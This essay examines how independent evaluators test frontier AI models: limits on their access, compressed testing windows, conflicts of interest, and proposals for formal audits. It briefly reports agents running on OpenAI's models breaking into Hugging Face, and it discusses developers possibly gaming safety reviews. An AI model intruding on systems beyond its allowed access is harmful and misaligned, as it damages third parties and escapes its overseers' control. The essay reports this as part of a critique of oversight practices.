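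Some arithmetic supports him. If a problem shows up in ten of a company's internal documents and a small team reads a random 2 percent of all the documents, the chance that it reads at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. In practice, evaluators follow leads, and the best leads often come from employees who already know where the problem is. "They tell you what you're missing," as Von Arx put it. A small team that is free to talk to any employee may well learn more than a large team without that freedom.

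In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, investigate. The researchers had planned to spend two days on site, but the work took six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. According to Mother Jones, there was so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

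Evaluators are often rushed as well. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days before its release, and according to NPR it got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and disclosed all of this. The disclosure lets readers give the result less weight, which they would not have known to do if told only that outside experts had tested the model.

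OpenAI also wants assessors to give it time to fix the problems they find before publishing them, a principle listed in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Computer security researchers commonly accept such a delay because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers, but they usually set a deadline, often 90 days, so that the company can't delay forever. Unless someone outside the company then checks the repair, the public has only the company's word that it fixed the problem.

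### Evaluators who need to be invited back

Neither company let an outside body choose its evaluators. In many cases, OpenAI also gets to approve the individual team members. For the most demanding bridges in Britain, the designer proposed the independent checker, but a public authority had to accept the choice. No authority has to accept the AI companies' choice of evaluators.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of *AI 2027*, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that offends a company may not be given access again, and it can't do its work without access. That risk can influence evaluators even if nobody threatens them. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that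 nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they admitted that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions.

This admission is unusually candid, and evaluators who wanted to hide the influence would not have mentioned it. But it also confirms that the influence exists, and readers can't see which sentences the influence changed.

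The people involved also know each other. METR has disclosed that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. It acknowledges that its free access to the companies' models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, but she told TIME (*Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees and had left partly because she thought a neutral third party should do this work.

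Evaluators have a fair reply. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Someone from outside the field might be more independent but much easier to fool. METR says it controls its own research methods and has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

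METR has contradicted its hosts before, most obviously when it said that Anthropic's public report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. This is the best evidence that it will do so again. It is the kind of track record Goldman recommends, but it is short and doesn't show what METR would do if a finding threatened to end its access.

Confidentiality also makes the evaluators' behaviour harder to interpret. In excerpts from its rules, METR (2026) tells staff not to comment on AI companies based on private information. Outside official communications, they should avoid even saying that no company is close to being able to do a certain task. The rule makes sense, since a company is unlikely to give access to people who talk about its secrets. But it means that when METR's staff say nothing alarming about a company, outsiders can't infer that they have seen nothing alarming.

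More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for this work. They ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR's terms at Anthropic largely meet the first two. Retaliation is harder to rule out in a voluntary arrangement, because a company can punish an evaluator by not renewing the agreement.

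### Audits, and who pays for them

In "Frontier AI Auditing" (January 2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues propose a more formal system in which auditors would have deep and secure access to private information. The auditors would verify what leading developers claim about safety and security, and compare the developers' practices with agreed standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance, in the engineering sense of grounds for confidence in a system rather than a speaker's promise. They range from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues treat the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

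The levels would help readers, because "independently assessed" can currently mean four business days of testing or several months with company laptops. They would also show what an assessment doesn't rule out. After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review. Nobody has shown that Anthropic did, but readers can't use such a review as their reason to believe a company is honest, because the review works only if the company is.

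Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and investors rely on the results, as defenders of the present arrangements could point out. That system failed badly at the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron the year before and about $27 million from other work for it. In 2002 Congress barred auditors of public companies from selling their clients most kinds of consulting, made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a board to inspect auditors.

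By that standard, METR's refusal of payment is stricter than financial auditing, while Accenture's other business with Anthropic is the kind of relationship the 2002 law was meant to discourage. The larger difference is that a public company must have an audit, even if it can replace an auditor it dislikes.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested how much the choice of checker matters. Industrial plants there had to have their pollution audited, and they picked and paid the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013) that auditors working under this system reported 7 percent of plants as exceeding the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of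 the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from random assignment. AI evaluators may also care more about their subject than the Gujarat auditors did, and a model's dangers are much harder to measure than smoke. Still, most of these remedies would be easy to copy. An outside body could hold the money and assign qualified evaluators, and a second team could repeat a few of the tests without notice. The outside body would have few evaluators to choose from, since there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world.

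The voluntary, one-page White House accord that leading AI companies signed in late September requires much less. The signatories pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord sets no rules for these reviews. The European Union's AI Act recommends but doesn't require that large developers use outside evaluators.

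OpenAI has said that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. They plausibly do, but a narrow review whose publication the company could block would seemingly support those commitments too.
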